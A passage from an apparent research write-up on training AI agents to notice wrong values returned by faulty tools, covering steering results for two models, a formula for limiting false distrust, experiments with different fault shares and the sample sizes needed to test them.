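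With mild steering, Qwen adopted 13 fewer wrong values and solved six more problems with the corrupted tool, and it solved no fewer with the correct one. At the same strength, Gemma solved ten fewer problems with the corrupted tool. The benefit for Qwen may be slightly overstated, because this strength was the best of several tested on the same 100 problems.

### Choosing the share of faults and the acceptance limits

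These results don't support a universal fault rate for training, but a developer can choose one by experiment:

1. **Estimate the real fault rate.** Use logs and spot checks to estimate how often each tool returns a wrong value in normal use. The result will be uncertain, so work with a range.
2. **Set a limit on false distrust.** Decide what share of alarms must be real, v, and combine it with the share of runs that contain a fault, p:

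   highest false-distrust rate = detection rate × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

If an agent detects 58.8% of faults and faults occur in 1% of runs, its false distrust rate can be at most 0.6% if half of its alarms must be real, or 2.4% if one in five is enough. To test how training affects this rate, developers can train several copies of the same model with the same tasks, learning rate and number of steps, but with faults in 0%, 10%, 25% and 50% of episodes. The right behaviour must be able to earn full reward in every episode. The copy with no faults separates the effect of the faults from the effect of further training. Detection and false distrust can be measured on separate sets of faulty and clean tasks, because a test with a realistic 1% of faults would produce very few to measure. The real fault rate is then used to calculate what share of alarms would be real. Developers should set the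 limits for rejecting a copy before training. For example, a copy might fail if its clean accuracy is more than 2 points below that of the copy with no faults, if it uses over 10% more calls or tokens on clean tasks, or if its false distrust exceeds the chosen limit. The best choice is the lowest fault share that works, because if adoption of wrong values is about the same at 10% and 50%, the extra faults add risk without a benefit.

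The tests have to be large enough to show whether the limits are met. About 500 independent clean runs without a false alarm would support a false-distrust limit of 0.6%. If one task in ten has a different outcome in the two copies, measuring the difference in clean accuracy to within 2 percentage points would take about 960 tasks. With the 199 tasks in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, the margin of error would be 4.4 points.

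If every copy that resists wrong values also raises too many false alarms, the developer can increase the penalty for false alarms or add a final stage of training with a realistic fault rate, then measure detection again in case it has fallen. If the agent states a probability that a tool return is faulty, the developer can also correct that probability without more training. For example, an agent trained with faults in half of its returns might report an 80% chance of a fault, or odds of 4 to 1. If only one return in 100 is faulty in actual use, dividing those odds by 99 gives a probability of about 4%. This correction works only if the agent's stated probabilities were accurate at the training fault rate.
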